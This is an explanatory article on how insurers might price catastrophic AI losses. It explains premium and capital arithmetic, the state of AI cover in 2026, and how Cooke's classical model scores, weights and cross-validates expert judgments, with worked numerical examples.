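# Structured expert judgment in pricing catastrophic AI risk

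## Insurance premiums, claims data and the risk of large AI losses

Structured expert judgment is a method for getting probabilities from specialists when there are too few records to estimate them from data. An analyst puts carefully worded questions to a panel, asks each member for a range of values with stated odds, and tests and combines the answers by rules written in advance. Scientists and engineers have used it to estimate the dangers of volcanoes, dams and nuclear plants. Insurers of artificial intelligence (AI) now face a similar shortage of records. They can study lawsuits over a chatbot that invented a refund policy or a model trained on copyrighted books, but they have no claims from the events that could cost them most, such as a fault in one popular model that harms thousands of businesses in the same week. An insurer has to quote a single premium even though competent people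 give probabilities for AI catastrophe that differ by factors of a hundred or more.

### How an insurer builds a premium

The core of a premium is the expected claim payment, or pure premium. It is calculated by multiplying how often policyholders claim (frequency) by the average cost of a claim (severity). Motor insurance suits this method well because accidents are frequent and insurers record them. For example, if an insurer has 100,000 similar motor policies and 5% of policyholders claim each year, at an average cost of $4,000, the pure premium is 0.05 × $4,000 = $200.

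The insurer can also use these records to estimate how far a year's losses can stray from the average. Suppose individual claims average $4,000 with a standard deviation of $6,000, and drivers' accidents are independent of one another. Total claims then average $20 million a year with a standard deviation of only about $0.5 million, because good and bad luck largely cancel across 5,000 claims. Actuaries draw this spread as an exceedance curve, which gives the probability that the year's losses exceed any given amount. For the motor insurer, the exceedance probability is about 50% at $20 million, 10% at $20.6 million and 0.5% at $21.3 million.

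Insurers set aside reserves for the claims they expect, and the law requires them to hold further capital for worse years. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) says that under regimes such as the European Union's Solvency II, insurers must typically hold at least enough to absorb a 1-in-200-year loss, which they have a 0.5% chance of exceeding in any single year. The motor insurer therefore needs about $1.3 million beyond its expected claims, or $13 a policy. Investors who supply this capital want a return, which at 10% a year adds a capital load of $1.30 to each policy. If expenses and profit take 30% of the final price, the premium is ($200 + $1.30) ÷ 0.7, or about $288.

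A second hypothetical insurer also has 100,000 policies and a pure premium of $200, but all its claims come from one cause. In one year out of 100, every policyholder loses $20,000 at once, and in the other 99 there are no claims.

| | Motor insurer, separate accidents | Insurer with one shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Pure premium per policy | $200 | $200 |
| 1-in-200-year loss, all policies | $21.3 million | $2 billion |
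| Capital beyond expected claims, per policy | $13 | $19,800 |
| Capital load per policy, at 10% | $1.30 | $1,980 |
| Premium per policy | about $288 | about $3,114 |

The expected loss is the same, but the price is almost eleven times higher. Selling more policies does not help the second insurer, because each new customer adds another $20,000 to its losses in the same bad year. Insurers call this accumulation risk.

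The second insurer's figures also depend on an annual probability of 1%, which claims data cannot confirm. A century of records would contain one such year on average, and there is about a 37% chance that it would contain none. If the true probability were 0.1%, the pure premium would fall to $20, and the event would be rarer than 1 in 200, so the insurer would need no capital against it under the standard alone. If the probability were 10%, the pure premium alone would be $2,000.

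An insurer can reduce its exposure without a better estimate by setting a policy limit, which is the most it will pay under a contract. A limit of $5,000 would cut the second insurer's losses in its worst year to $500 million and its premium, on the same assumptions, to about $779, but each policyholder would bear the remaining $15,000. Insurers who cannot estimate a probability sometimes rely on the limit rather than the price.

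### What can stand in for AI claims data

Trout and colleagues have sketched a formula for pricing insurance on AI agents, which are AI systems that plan and act with little human oversight. Cristian Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells this insurance, so the proposal comes partly from an interested party. The formula multiplies severity, probability and exposure, adjusts the result for the system's design and the customer's sector, multiplies by a loading for accumulation risk, and divides by one minus the profit margin.

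A motor insurer would take most of these terms from its records, but Trout and colleagues propose substitutes for AI. The cost of comparable human mistakes can guide estimates of severity, since a chatbot that reproduces protected text creates much the same legal liability as an employee who does so. Red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to break a system, can indicate how bad a failure might get. They would estimate probability by simulating normal use and counting the failures, and exposure by measuring actual usage, much as some motor insurers track mileage.

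This could work for everyday errors. If an agent issues a wrong refund in 1 of every 10,000 simulated conversations, an underwriter can use that rate to estimate expected losses. The accumulation loading, which covers losses that hit many customers at once, is harder to estimate, and it is where Trout and colleagues see the greatest uncertainty. Tests of one customer's agent do not measure the chance that the underlying model fails for every customer at the same time. Trout and colleagues judge this risk to be low for now, or manageable by excluding it from coverage, but they expect that to change quickly.

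Even the AI claims that have already arisen have no typical size. In *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, the Washington think tank CSIS compares a loss of 812 Canadian dollars over an Air Canada chatbot with Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement and concludes that a premium without a stable average loss "is a guess". The comparison somewhat overstates the problem, because a dispute about training data and a chatbot's false promise are different kinds of claim, and an underwriter would price them separately. But the underwriter would have only a handful of cases of each kind.

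### Which AI losses an insurer could pay

AI tail risk is the risk of rare, very large losses caused by AI systems, often affecting many policyholders at once. Such a loss can begin with the failure or misuse of a model that many firms share. Three providers account for more than 80% of business deployments, according to a figure cited by Trout and colleagues, so a single defect could trigger cyber, professional and general liability policies across unrelated industries. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon, quoted by CSIS, worries about an AI provider's mistake "that ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses". For a comparison from conventional technology, Insurance Business' *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns* puts the losses from a November 2025 outage at a major provider at $5 billion to $15 billion.

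A tail loss can also fall on a single defendant. A court might hold a developer liable for a mass-harm event, such as a biological attack that someone prepared with help from its model. The claim might then involve few policies, but it could exhaust all of them.

Either loss is at least partly insurable because there are still people to make claims, a contract or a court can fix the amount, and an insurer can still pay up to its limit. Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to absorb catastrophes in the low tens of billions of dollars, under strain. They call risks above roughly $50 billion societal-scale, and think governments would have to provide most of the capacity for them. Private insurers can still sell the first layer. Under the American scheme for nuclear accidents, they cover about the first $500 million, the nuclear industry collectively covers about the next $13 billion,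 and the government backs the rest. An insurer of the first layer needs to know the probability that losses reach that layer and how much of it they would use up. Its own payment is the same whether the whole disaster costs $100 billion or $1 trillion.

Human extinction is outside the definition. Nobody would be left to claim or to pay, so its probability adds nothing to the pure premium of any policy. Trout and colleagues accept that no institution can insure it, although they think that insuring risks correlated with extinction might help to control them. Public documents often group extinction with catastrophes that people would survive. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in the filing for its stock market listing. An insurer setting a premium needs separate probabilities for the catastrophic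 and existential risks, because only the catastrophic ones can produce a claim.

### Risk, ambiguity and the use of experts

In 1921, the economist Frank Knight distinguished gambles with measurable odds from gambles without them. A motor insurer faces the first kind, called risk, because it knows the crash rate even though it cannot predict who will crash. Ambiguity is uncertainty about the probability itself, as when experts or models disagree. A low probability is not necessarily ambiguous. For example, if every good model puts the probability of a loss at 1 in 1,000, the insurer faces a small risk and little ambiguity. It faces much more ambiguity if some experts estimate 1 in 10 and others 1 in 10,000.

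In 1961, Daniel Ellsberg described how people tend to prefer known odds to unknown ones. If there is a prize for drawing a red ball, most would rather draw from an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than from one with 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. They make the same choice when the prize is for drawing a black ball, although no single estimate of the unknown mixture can justify both choices. An insurer with the same aversion to unknown odds adds an ambiguity load, an extra charge because the probability is uncertain or in dispute.

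Structured expert judgment gives an insurer a written record of what its experts believe and how much they disagree. In the best-known version, Roger Cooke's classical model, the experts also answer test questions to which the analyst already knows the answers, and the analyst uses their scores to weight their judgments.

An opinion survey, by contrast, describes what a group thinks. It can reach many more people than an expert panel, but it seldom tests how well they estimate. The Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 people in the London insurance market in mid-2025 and cautioned, as quoted by CSIS, that the answers mostly reflected "views and opinions rather than data". Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of Lloyd's underwriters thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately, while only one in five businesses in a Deloitte survey reported mature governance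 of autonomous agents. They take the gap as a sign that underwriters are poorly calibrated. That may be right, but the surveys differed in their questions and respondents, and neither included a question with a checkable answer that could settle the point.

An underwriter's hunch is quicker to obtain than a survey or a panel judgment, and it may be very good in a line of business the underwriter knows well. But it leaves others little to examine. The underwriter may never write down the reasoning, and others cannot tell from a quoted price how much reflects the estimated loss and how much reflects caution or eagerness to win the business.

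### AI cover in late 2026

Most insured AI exposure falls under policies that neither mention nor exclude AI. Aon puts this "silent" share above 90%, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, an October 2026 Wall Street Journal report reprinted in Hindustan Times. Insurers have begun to exclude AI explicitly. Verisk's Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in 2026. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* describes the broadest of these, which removes coverage for bodily injury, property damage and personal or advertising injury arising from generative AI from a general liability policy.

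State regulators have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI damages, according to a press report cited by CSIS. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* counts 2,369 such exclusions filed across 49 states by mid-2026. These figures mostly measure what insurers are permitted to exclude, not how often they apply the exclusions. Bloomberg Law describes the rollout so far as limited, and the insurer AIG told CSIS's sources that it had no current plans to apply the exclusion it had filed. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, wrote to leading insurers in October that it would advise clients to look elsewhere if an insurer imposed AI exclusions.

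Specialist AI cover is growing from a small base. National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks* reports that the reinsurer Munich Re offers limits of up to $50 million for errors by AI models, and that Cowbell, an American cyber insurer, has announced a policy for smaller businesses that use AI agents, available from January 2027. OpenAI had reportedly obtained cover of up to $300 million by late 2025. The head of the AI insurer Testudo told the Wall Street Journal that the largest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover, but that nobody sells it. In its IPO filing, quoted in National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*, Anthropic concedes that the entire insurance industry may lack the capacity or expertise for a catastrophic AI incident.

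In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. They found that different insurers cover different types of threat. Some cover declining model accuracy, while others cover false output or deepfake fraud. The researchers used public materials, including marketing pages, so their results show what insurers advertise and may overstate what insurers would pay. They consider only one threat, the failure of a shared model, to be both new and systemic.

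Underwriters who do want to price AI risk complain that they cannot turn the results of available tests into loss estimates. According to Global Reinsurance, the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re objected in June 2026 that benchmarks score a model's capability on fixed tasks and so miss much of how it behaves in use. The consultant Joerg Proeve writes in Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* that he has seen no public demonstration of the full chain from a test result to loss frequency, then severity, then a portfolio of policies. He adds that an insurer that runs its own tests cannot offer the results as independent evidence.

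Trout and colleagues offer a partial answer by proposing to test each customer's own system under realistic conditions instead of relying on general benchmarks. Enough simulated conversations could show how often an agent errs in ordinary service. But they could show how often a failure would affect thousands of firms only if someone had first decided how such a failure might happen and how often to include it in the simulation.

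## How Cooke's classical model scores and weights experts

An engineer who decides how often a simulation should include a shared model failure is making an expert judgment, and usually nobody checks how good it is. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, has worked since the 1980s on a way to check. His classical model scores experts on seed questions, which come from their own field and have answers the analyst already knows or will soon know. The scores determine how much weight each expert's opinion gets on the target questions, which the client needs answered but has no data for.

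The client and the experts accept this procedure before anyone gives an answer. Cooke calls the result a rational consensus, in which the experts accept the rule for combining their views but may still disagree about the volcano or reactor they are assessing. The rule depends on the large assumption that experts who do well on the seed questions will also do well on the target questions. Hanea and Nane (2021) state this assumption openly in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*.

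### Choosing experts and writing seed questions

Analysts usually find experts by peer nomination. They ask people in the field to name others whose knowledge they respect, and record the answers. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, describe a panel convened to estimate the damage done by invasive species that reached the North American Great Lakes on ocean-going ships. The organisers searched the scientific literature, asked senior researchers for recommendations, and recruited nine academics, consultants and government scientists.

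Colson and Cooke advise against letting experts weight one another. They cite a review of six panels in which peer ratings followed years of experience and publication records, but not how well the experts did when tested.

The Great Lakes panel answered 13 seed questions about the year 2006, such as the weight of fish landed commercially and the number of days people spent sportfishing. Government agencies had not yet published these figures, so the experts could not look them up. The 41 target questions covered the same quantities in 2025, and what they would have been in both years if ships had never brought in invasive species. Nobody can observe the Great Lakes without those species, so performance on the seed questions was the only numerical check available.

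According to Hanea and Nane, the best seed questions are forecasts in the same field as the targets. Forecasts in a neighbouring field are a reasonable substitute, and so are past figures that the experts have not seen. For a study of *Salmonella* in Dutch provinces, for example, an analyst might use confidential reports of earlier outbreaks there. In *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices*, the targets were future price changes, so the facilitator wrote seed questions about past ones. Such questions are harder to write for catastrophic AI losses because there are no comparable past losses.

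General-knowledge questions, such as the population of a famous city, do not work as seeds. Colson and Cooke report that experts do no better on them than other people, and that an expert's score on them does not predict her score in her own field. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes an experiment in which teachers at a technical training institution answered technical questions more accurately and informatively than their students. Seed questions have to draw on this kind of specialist knowledge. In the training slides *Classical model*, Colson also tells analysts to avoid questions whose answers an expert could google.

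Hanea and Nane recommend that seed and target questions take exactly the same form, because skill at one task may not carry over to another. They cite two studies in which experts who were better at giving ranges for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how quantities depend on each other. They also recommend a dry run, in which one or two specialists look for ambiguous wording. Specialists who help write the seed questions cannot then sit on the panel.

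### Eliciting percentiles and recording reasons

For each question, the expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile. Suppose the question is how many of an insurer's 1,000 business customers would lose a full day's work if a popular AI model went offline. An expert who answers 50, 200 and 600 thinks there is a 5% chance that the true number is below 50, a 50% chance that it is below 200 and a 95% chance that it is below 600.

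Few people have practice at estimating percentiles, so the facilitator trains the experts first, sometimes with questions about the weather. Small numbers are especially difficult. Hanea and Nane imagine an expert who is asked how many of ten healthy coral reefs will become diseased, and whose best estimate is one. The only lower whole number she can give as her 5th percentile is zero, but that would imply a 5% chance of a negative number of diseased reefs. Experts who think a percentage is tiny often give 0% as their lower figure for the same reason. The facilitator can suggest that they think in frequencies, such as cases per million. If that fails, the analyst usually replaces the zero with a very small positive number.

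In Cooke's original version, the facilitator interviewed each expert alone and in person. Analysts now also use workshops and video calls. Discussing the questions beforehand can clear up misunderstandings, but it can also let a forceful expert sway the others. The facilitator records each expert's reasons so that later readers can see the evidence behind an estimate. According to a document published by Food Standards Australia New Zealand (2024), reviewers can examine the experts' names, their assessments and all the calculations, but public reports never link a named expert to a particular answer.

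### Scoring statistical accuracy

An expert's three percentiles divide the possible answers into four intervals. If her stated odds are right, the true answers should fall into these intervals in the proportions p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05) over many questions. The analyst compares p with s, the observed proportions.

Suppose two experts, Anna and Ben, each answer ten seed questions.

| Where the true answer fell | Expected count | Anna | Ben |
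|---|---|---|---|
| Below the 5th percentile | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
| Between the 5th and 50th | 4.5 | 4 | 2 |
| Between the 50th and 95th | 4.5 | 5 | 2 |
| Above the 95th percentile | 0.5 | 0 | 3 |

Anna's ranges missed one answer out of ten, as they should on average, while Ben's ranges missed six. Ben is overconfident because his ranges were much too narrow for what he knew.

The analyst measures the gap between s and p by their relative information, also known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

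I(s, p) = s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and an empty interval contributes zero. The result is zero if the proportions match exactly, and it grows as they move apart. For Anna, it is

0.1 ln(0.1/0.05) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.45) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.45) + 0 = 0.069 − 0.047 + 0.053 = 0.075.

The analyst then multiplies each expert's relative information by 2N, where N is the number of seed questions. With 10 seed questions, Anna's statistic is 20 × 0.075, or about 1.5, and Ben's is 20 × 0.751, or about 15.0.

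Even an expert with perfect judgment would rarely match p exactly on ten questions, so the analyst has to allow for luck. If the expert's percentiles are right and the seed questions are independent of one another, 2N·I(s, p) approximately follows a chi-square distribution with 3 degrees of freedom (three because the four proportions must add up to one). Statistical accuracy is the resulting p-value, or the probability that an accurate expert would get a statistic at least as large by chance. Anna's is 0.68, so her results give no reason to doubt her. Ben's is 0.0018, so an accurate expert would do at least this badly only about once in 550 tests.

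Statistical accuracy does not measure how close an expert's estimates are to the truth. If all ten true answers fell inside an expert's ranges but below her medians, she would score about 0.001, because she consistently guesses too high. Hanea and Nane compare two imaginary experts who answer ten seed questions. One gets the best possible score, 0.83. The other gives the same answers, except that four of her medians are exactly right, and scores only 0.39. The formula counts a true answer that equals the median as falling below it, which leaves the two middle intervals unbalanced. Hanea and Nane therefore advise analysts to ignore modest differences between good scores.

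Ten questions are also a small sample. Nane and Cooke (2023), in *Convolution of Scale Invariant Continuous Ranked Probability Scores*, acknowledge that the chi-square approximation is not very good with so few questions, and that the test can detect only large differences between experts. Williams, Wilson and Wilson (2020), in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*, cite a calculation that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgments. The gap between Anna and Ben is large enough to detect with ten questions, but many real gaps are smaller.

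The independence assumption can also fail. If a cold winter reduces fish catches in every lake, an expert may miss five seed questions for the same reason. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, simulated well-calibrated experts answering related questions and found that a test meant to reject 5% of them rejected up to 68%. In three social science studies, Calleo estimates that 18 to 21 seed questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones, although the results for individual experts depended on the model used for the dependence between questions.

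Calleo's simplest correction reduces N to the number of independent questions that would carry the same information. If Anna and Ben's ten questions carried only as much information as six independent ones, Ben's statistic would fall to 9.0 and his score would rise to 0.029, while Anna's score would rise to 0.83. Ben would still look overconfident, but Anna's score would be about 28 times his instead of about 380 times.

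### Turning scores into weights

An expert could avoid overconfidence by giving ranges so wide that they were useless. The information score favours experts who commit themselves to narrower ones. For each question, the analyst takes the smallest range that covers every expert's percentiles and the true answer, if there is one, and extends it by 10% at each end. An expert who spread her probability evenly over this background range would score zero. Otherwise, her score on one question is

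p₁ ln(p₁/r₁) + p₂ ln(p₂/r₂) + p₃ ln(p₃/r₃) + p₄ ln(p₄/r₄),

where r₁ to r₄ are the shares of the background range that her four intervals cover. The analyst averages this over the seed questions. If the experts' answers span more than four orders of magnitude, Hanea and Nane recommend measuring the range on a logarithmic scale.

For a question about a percentage, the background range can run from 0 to 100. If Anna answers 30, 50 and 70, her information score is 0.55. If Ben answers 45, 50 and 55, his score is 1.76. Ben's range is a quarter as wide as Anna's, but his score is only about three times as high.

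An expert's weight is proportional to her statistical accuracy times her information score, or zero if her accuracy is below a cutoff. Suppose Anna's and Ben's scores on this question are typical for them. Anna's product is 0.68 × 0.55, or about 0.37, and Ben's is 0.0018 × 1.76, or about 0.003. Without a cutoff, Anna gets 99.2% of the weight and Ben gets 0.8%.

Ben cannot realistically make up the difference by narrowing his ranges further. He would need an information score about 380 times Anna's. Because the score grows only with the logarithm of precision, his range on this question would have to be around 10⁻⁹⁹ percentage points wide.

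According to Colson and Cooke, experts' information scores within a study typically differ by a factor of about three, while their accuracy scores differ by several orders of magnitude. In *A novel approach for evaluating contact patterns and risk mitigation strategies*, a study of COVID-19 precautions in English primary schools, 27 teachers answered seven seed questions. One teacher had an information score of 2.64 but a statistical accuracy of about 4 in a billion. Another, with a lower information score of 1.57 but an accuracy of 0.18, received more than a fifth of the total weight.

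To choose the cutoff, the software tries each expert's accuracy score in turn, drops everyone below it, and combines the rest. It scores each combination on the seed questions as if it were another expert, and the analyst keeps the cutoff that gives the highest product of accuracy and information. This can remove most of a panel. The accuracy scores of the nine Great Lakes experts ranged from 0.45 to about 1 in a billion, and only two experts received any weight. Colson and Cooke found that in 15 of 33 studies, a single expert received all the weight.

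When one expert receives all the weight, it is often because adding others would dilute the best expert's answers, not because everyone else did badly. Experts with zero weight still have a little influence, since their percentiles help set the background range. Even so, a client who recruited a panel to hear a range of views may be surprised to receive one person's view.

Analysts can also use item weights, which replace an expert's average information score with her score on each question. An expert who gives a wide range because she knows little about a topic then gets less weight on that question. Her statistical accuracy score is the same for every question, so her weight seldom changes dramatically.

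### What the weights do to an estimate

The final step is to average the experts' probability distributions using these weights. Suppose the target question asks what percentage of an insurer's customers would claim if an AI model they all use failed. Anna answers 10, 20 and 40, and Ben answers 60, 65 and 70. The table shows the results of different ways of combining their answers, with a background range from 0 to 100.

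| Method of combining | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance weights, Ben below the cutoff | 10 | 20 | 40 | 24 |
| Performance weights, no cutoff | 10 | 20 | 49 | 24 |
| Equal weights | 11 | 50 | 70 | 44 |
| Average of the percentiles | 35 | 42.5 | 55 | 44 |

The choice of weights affects an insurer's expected claims, which depend on the mean. Equal weights would nearly double the expected cost of a failure compared with performance weights. Even small weights can also shift the upper tail, which insurers use to decide how much capital to hold. Ben's 0.8% weight barely moves the mean, but it raises the 95th percentile from 40 to 49.

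Some analysts average the experts' percentiles because the calculation is easier. Here that gives a range of 35 to 55, but Anna thinks there is only about a 1 in 8 chance that the range contains the answer, and Ben thinks the chance is less than 1 in 50. The mean is the same as with equal weights, but the upper tail is much thinner because averaging percentiles hides the experts' disagreement. An insurer that relied on this method would therefore hold less capital.

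### Why experts have reason to answer honestly

Experts who know they will be scored might widen their ranges to avoid misses, or narrow them to appear knowledgeable. A scoring rule is strictly proper if an expert can get her best expected score only by stating her true beliefs. With a suitable cutoff, Cooke's combined score has this property in the long run, as the number of seed questions grows. Over many questions, an expert who widens her ranges will have too few misses and one who narrows them will have too many, and either error sharply lowers her statistical accuracy.

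The incentive to give honest ranges is weaker with only ten questions. An expert whose ranges capture all ten answers, split evenly around her medians, still has a statistical accuracy of 0.55, so a cautious expert can widen her ranges somewhat without lowering that part of her score much. Calleo notes critics' objection that the accuracy score is not a proper scoring rule. Cooke's claim applies only to the product of both scores, and only over many questions.

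Well-known scoring rules encourage honesty on every question, but Nane and Cooke argue that they can fail to identify good experts. They imagine someone who gives a 50% chance of heads on each of 100 coin tosses. Under these rules, she receives the same total score whether the coin lands heads 50 times or 100 times, although 100 heads would be overwhelming evidence that her probabilities were wrong.

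They also compare two weather forecasters over 1,000 days. Both give a 5% chance of rain on 100 days, 15% on another 100, and so on up to 95%. For the calibrated forecaster, it rains on exactly the stated share of days in each group. For the other, it never rains when the forecast is below 50% and always rains when it is above. Under the standard quadratic rule, where higher is better, the calibrated forecaster scores 0.67 and the other scores 0.84.

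Nane and Cooke treat this as a defect of the rule, but whether it is one depends on what the forecast is for. The forecaster who is always on the right side of 50% would be better for someone planning a picnic, but not for an insurer selling rain cover, because premiums depend on the stated probability. Using that forecaster's probabilities, the insurer would charge for a 45% risk on days when it never rains and for a 55% risk on days when it always does.

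### Equal weights, Delphi, IDEA and the Sheffield method

The simplest alternative is to give every expert equal weight. This preserves disagreement, often as a wide distribution with more than one peak, and it needs no seed questions. Its supporters doubt that a short test can reliably separate good experts from lucky ones. Williams and colleagues cite several studies in which equal weights performed about as well as more complicated schemes, or only slightly worse. Larger comparisons of equal and performance weights have since produced more evidence for both sides.

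Other methods, such as Delphi and the Sheffield method, try to reduce disagreement by letting experts learn from each other. *Online training courses on Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (Sahlin, 2024) describes guidance from the European Food Safety Authority that covers both alongside Cooke's method.

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed Delphi in the 1950s. Each expert submits an estimate and the reasons for it, usually anonymously. A facilitator circulates the answers, and the experts can revise their own over several rounds. Ben might learn that Anna's low estimate assumes most customers have a backup system, and lower his own. If the experts still disagree, the facilitator can average their final answers. Delphi does not require a meeting, and anonymity makes it harder for a senior figure to impose a view. But when estimates converge, the final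 numbers do not show whether the experts learned something or disliked standing apart.

The IDEA protocol, short for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate", is a more recent variant of Delphi. Experts study the question, give a private estimate, discuss their reasoning, and then give a second private estimate. The analyst combines the results mathematically. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* used the discussion to share information and agree on the meaning of terms, but did not seek consensus, and it kept scores anonymous in both rounds to limit peer pressure. The average includes estimates that still differ after the discussion. The protocol's developers also present it as practical. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) attributes the slow uptake of structured methods in natural resource management to a shortage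 of examples showing that they can work with limited time and money.

The Sheffield method uses a facilitated meeting to produce one distribution that the whole group accepts. As Williams and colleagues describe it, the experts receive training in probability and declare their expertise, evidence and vested interests. Each privately gives a minimum, a maximum, a median and quartiles, and the facilitator fits a curve to each expert's answers. The group then compares the curves and discusses why they differ.

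The facilitator would ask Anna and Ben what a rational impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion and seeing all the evidence, so they would not have to agree with each other. They might settle on a distribution centred near Anna's estimate, with a long upper tail to reflect Ben's concerns. Supporters value this approach because people who understand the subject have checked that the final distribution makes sense, a check that averaging two incompatible views does not provide.

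Williams and colleagues tested the Sheffield method against the classical model and equal weights on a panel advising a clinical trial for motor neurone disease. All three combined distributions outperformed the individual experts' distributions, and the Sheffield method did best. Because the test used only one panel, the result may reflect a good discussion or a skilled facilitator as much as the method.

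Users of the classical model argue that a group can agree and still be wrong. A World Health Organization task force on foodborne disease chose Cooke's method partly because its transparent performance measures reduce the effect of individual experts' biases (*Attribution of global foodborne disease to specific foods*). The client can see why one opinion counted for more than another. But Colson and Cooke warn that reviewers or decision makers will reject the weights if they do not believe the seed questions measure the ability to answer the target questions.

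## Do performance weights improve on equal weights?

Cooke and his colleagues have published the answers that experts gave in dozens of studies, so anyone can check whether the weights help. The 45 studies completed by 2006 are hard to compare, because the number of experts ranged from 4 to 77 and the number of seed questions from 5 to 55. Later studies are more uniform. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) covers 33 of them, which the British government, the European Commission and other clients commissioned between 2006 and March 2015. The subjects included volcanic eruptions, airport safety and children's health insurance.

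Fewer than a third of the 320 experts in these studies were statistically accurate, as Colson and Cooke report in *Expert Elicitation*. The other 227 scored below 0.05, and about half of the 320 scored below 0.005. If every expert had been accurate, only about 16 would have scored below 0.05 by chance. Ben, the imaginary expert whose ranges missed six answers out of ten, scored 0.0018 and would have been fairly typical. The best expert still scored above 0.05 in all but seven of the panels. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) later extended the collection to 49 studies and 530 experts, about three-quarters of whom scored below 0.05.

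Simple averaging corrects much of this overconfidence because, when experts disagree, their narrow ranges together cover a wide one. The equal-weight combination scored below 0.05 in only one of the 33 studies. Performance weights therefore have to give narrower distributions than equal weights without losing too much accuracy, which is harder than beating the typical expert.

### Testing the weights on new questions

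On the seed questions, performance weights had a higher combined score (statistical accuracy times information) than equal weights in 32 of the 33 studies. But this comparison favors performance weights, because the analyst used the same questions to set the weights and chose the cutoff that gave the highest combined score. For comparison, suppose ten people each guess the results of ten coin tosses. There is an 85% chance that the best of them gets at least seven right, but that person should expect to get only five right on the next ten tosses.

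The ideal test would compare each combination with the true answers to the target questions, but analysts rarely learn those answers. They use cross-validation instead, setting the performance weights on some of the seed questions and testing both combinations on the rest. In a study with ten seed questions, Colson and Cooke use eight to set the weights and two to score both combinations, then average the results over all 45 ways of choosing the two test questions. Weights set on fewer questions would vary too much from one split to the next, but using eight leaves only two answers for each test.

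| | Questions that set the weights, 33 studies | Questions held back, 33 studies | Questions held back, 49 studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studies in which performance weights won | 32 | 26 | 42 |
| Typical combined score, relative to equal weights | 3.4 times | 1.4 times | 1.6 times |

If the two methods were equally good, the probability of at least 26 wins in 33 studies would be about 0.001, and the probability of at least 42 in 49 would be about 1 in 5 million. Performance weights do better on these questions, but by much less than the first column suggests.

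The number 26 also appears in a different comparison of the same 33 studies, reported in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model* (Cooke 2016). Performance weights have the best combined score in 26 studies, an average of the experts' percentiles does in four, and equal weights do in three. This comparison holds no questions back for testing, so it is weaker evidence than the cross-validation result.

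Performance weights lose statistical accuracy on new questions, a drop known as the out-of-sample penalty. When Colson and Cooke scored the combinations on all the seed questions, average accuracy was 0.55 for performance weights and 0.34 for equal weights. On the questions held back in the 49 studies, it was 0.43 for performance weights and 0.54 for equal weights. Performance weights still score better overall because their distributions are more informative. In the 33 studies, their information score was about twice that of equal weights, which corresponds to a 90% range roughly half as wide.

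The remaining advantage of performance weights is therefore mostly that they give narrower ranges, with a modest loss of accuracy. A health department choosing between two programmes may gladly accept that trade-off. An insurer has more reason to hesitate, because a range that is too narrow could leave it without enough capital in a bad year, while one that is too wide only makes its cover more expensive. The combined score does not account for this difference in consequences.

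The gain from performance weights depends mainly on whether the panel contains a very good expert. According to Cooke and colleagues, performance weights scored about 2.1 times as high as equal weights on new questions when the best expert's accuracy was above 0.5, but only 1.2 times as high when it was below. The number of experts made little difference.

Performance weights can also do much worse than equal weights. In one study of surgical procedures, they scored about 70% higher than equal weights on the full set of seed questions but less than half as high on questions held back. Equal weights also did better in two of the three volcano studies among the 33, although three studies are too few to draw a conclusion about volcanoes. Colson and Cooke suggest that analysts could run cross-validation in every study and consider equal weights where performance weights do worse.

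### Clemen's test and Cooke's reply

The decision analyst Robert Clemen was the first to ask whether the advantage of performance weights would hold on new questions. In *Comment on Cooke's classical method* (2008), he removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights and used them to predict the missing answer. Performance weights beat equal weights in 9 of the 14 studies he examined. If the two methods were equally good, performance weights would do at least that well about one time in five.

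Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, objected that removing single questions tilts the test against performance weights. Suppose one expert gives an 80% chance of heads on every toss of a coin, another gives 20%, and the coin lands heads five times and tails five times. The experts have done equally well, so they get equal weight, and the combined forecast is 50%. Now remove one of the tails. The remaining five heads and four tails make the first expert look four times as credible as the second, so the combined forecast rises to 68% for heads and gives only a 32% chance to the tail that was removed. Removing a head instead lowers the forecast for heads to 32%. The example is extreme because the experts are exactly tied, but it shows how an expert gains weight just when the analyst removes a question she got wrong.

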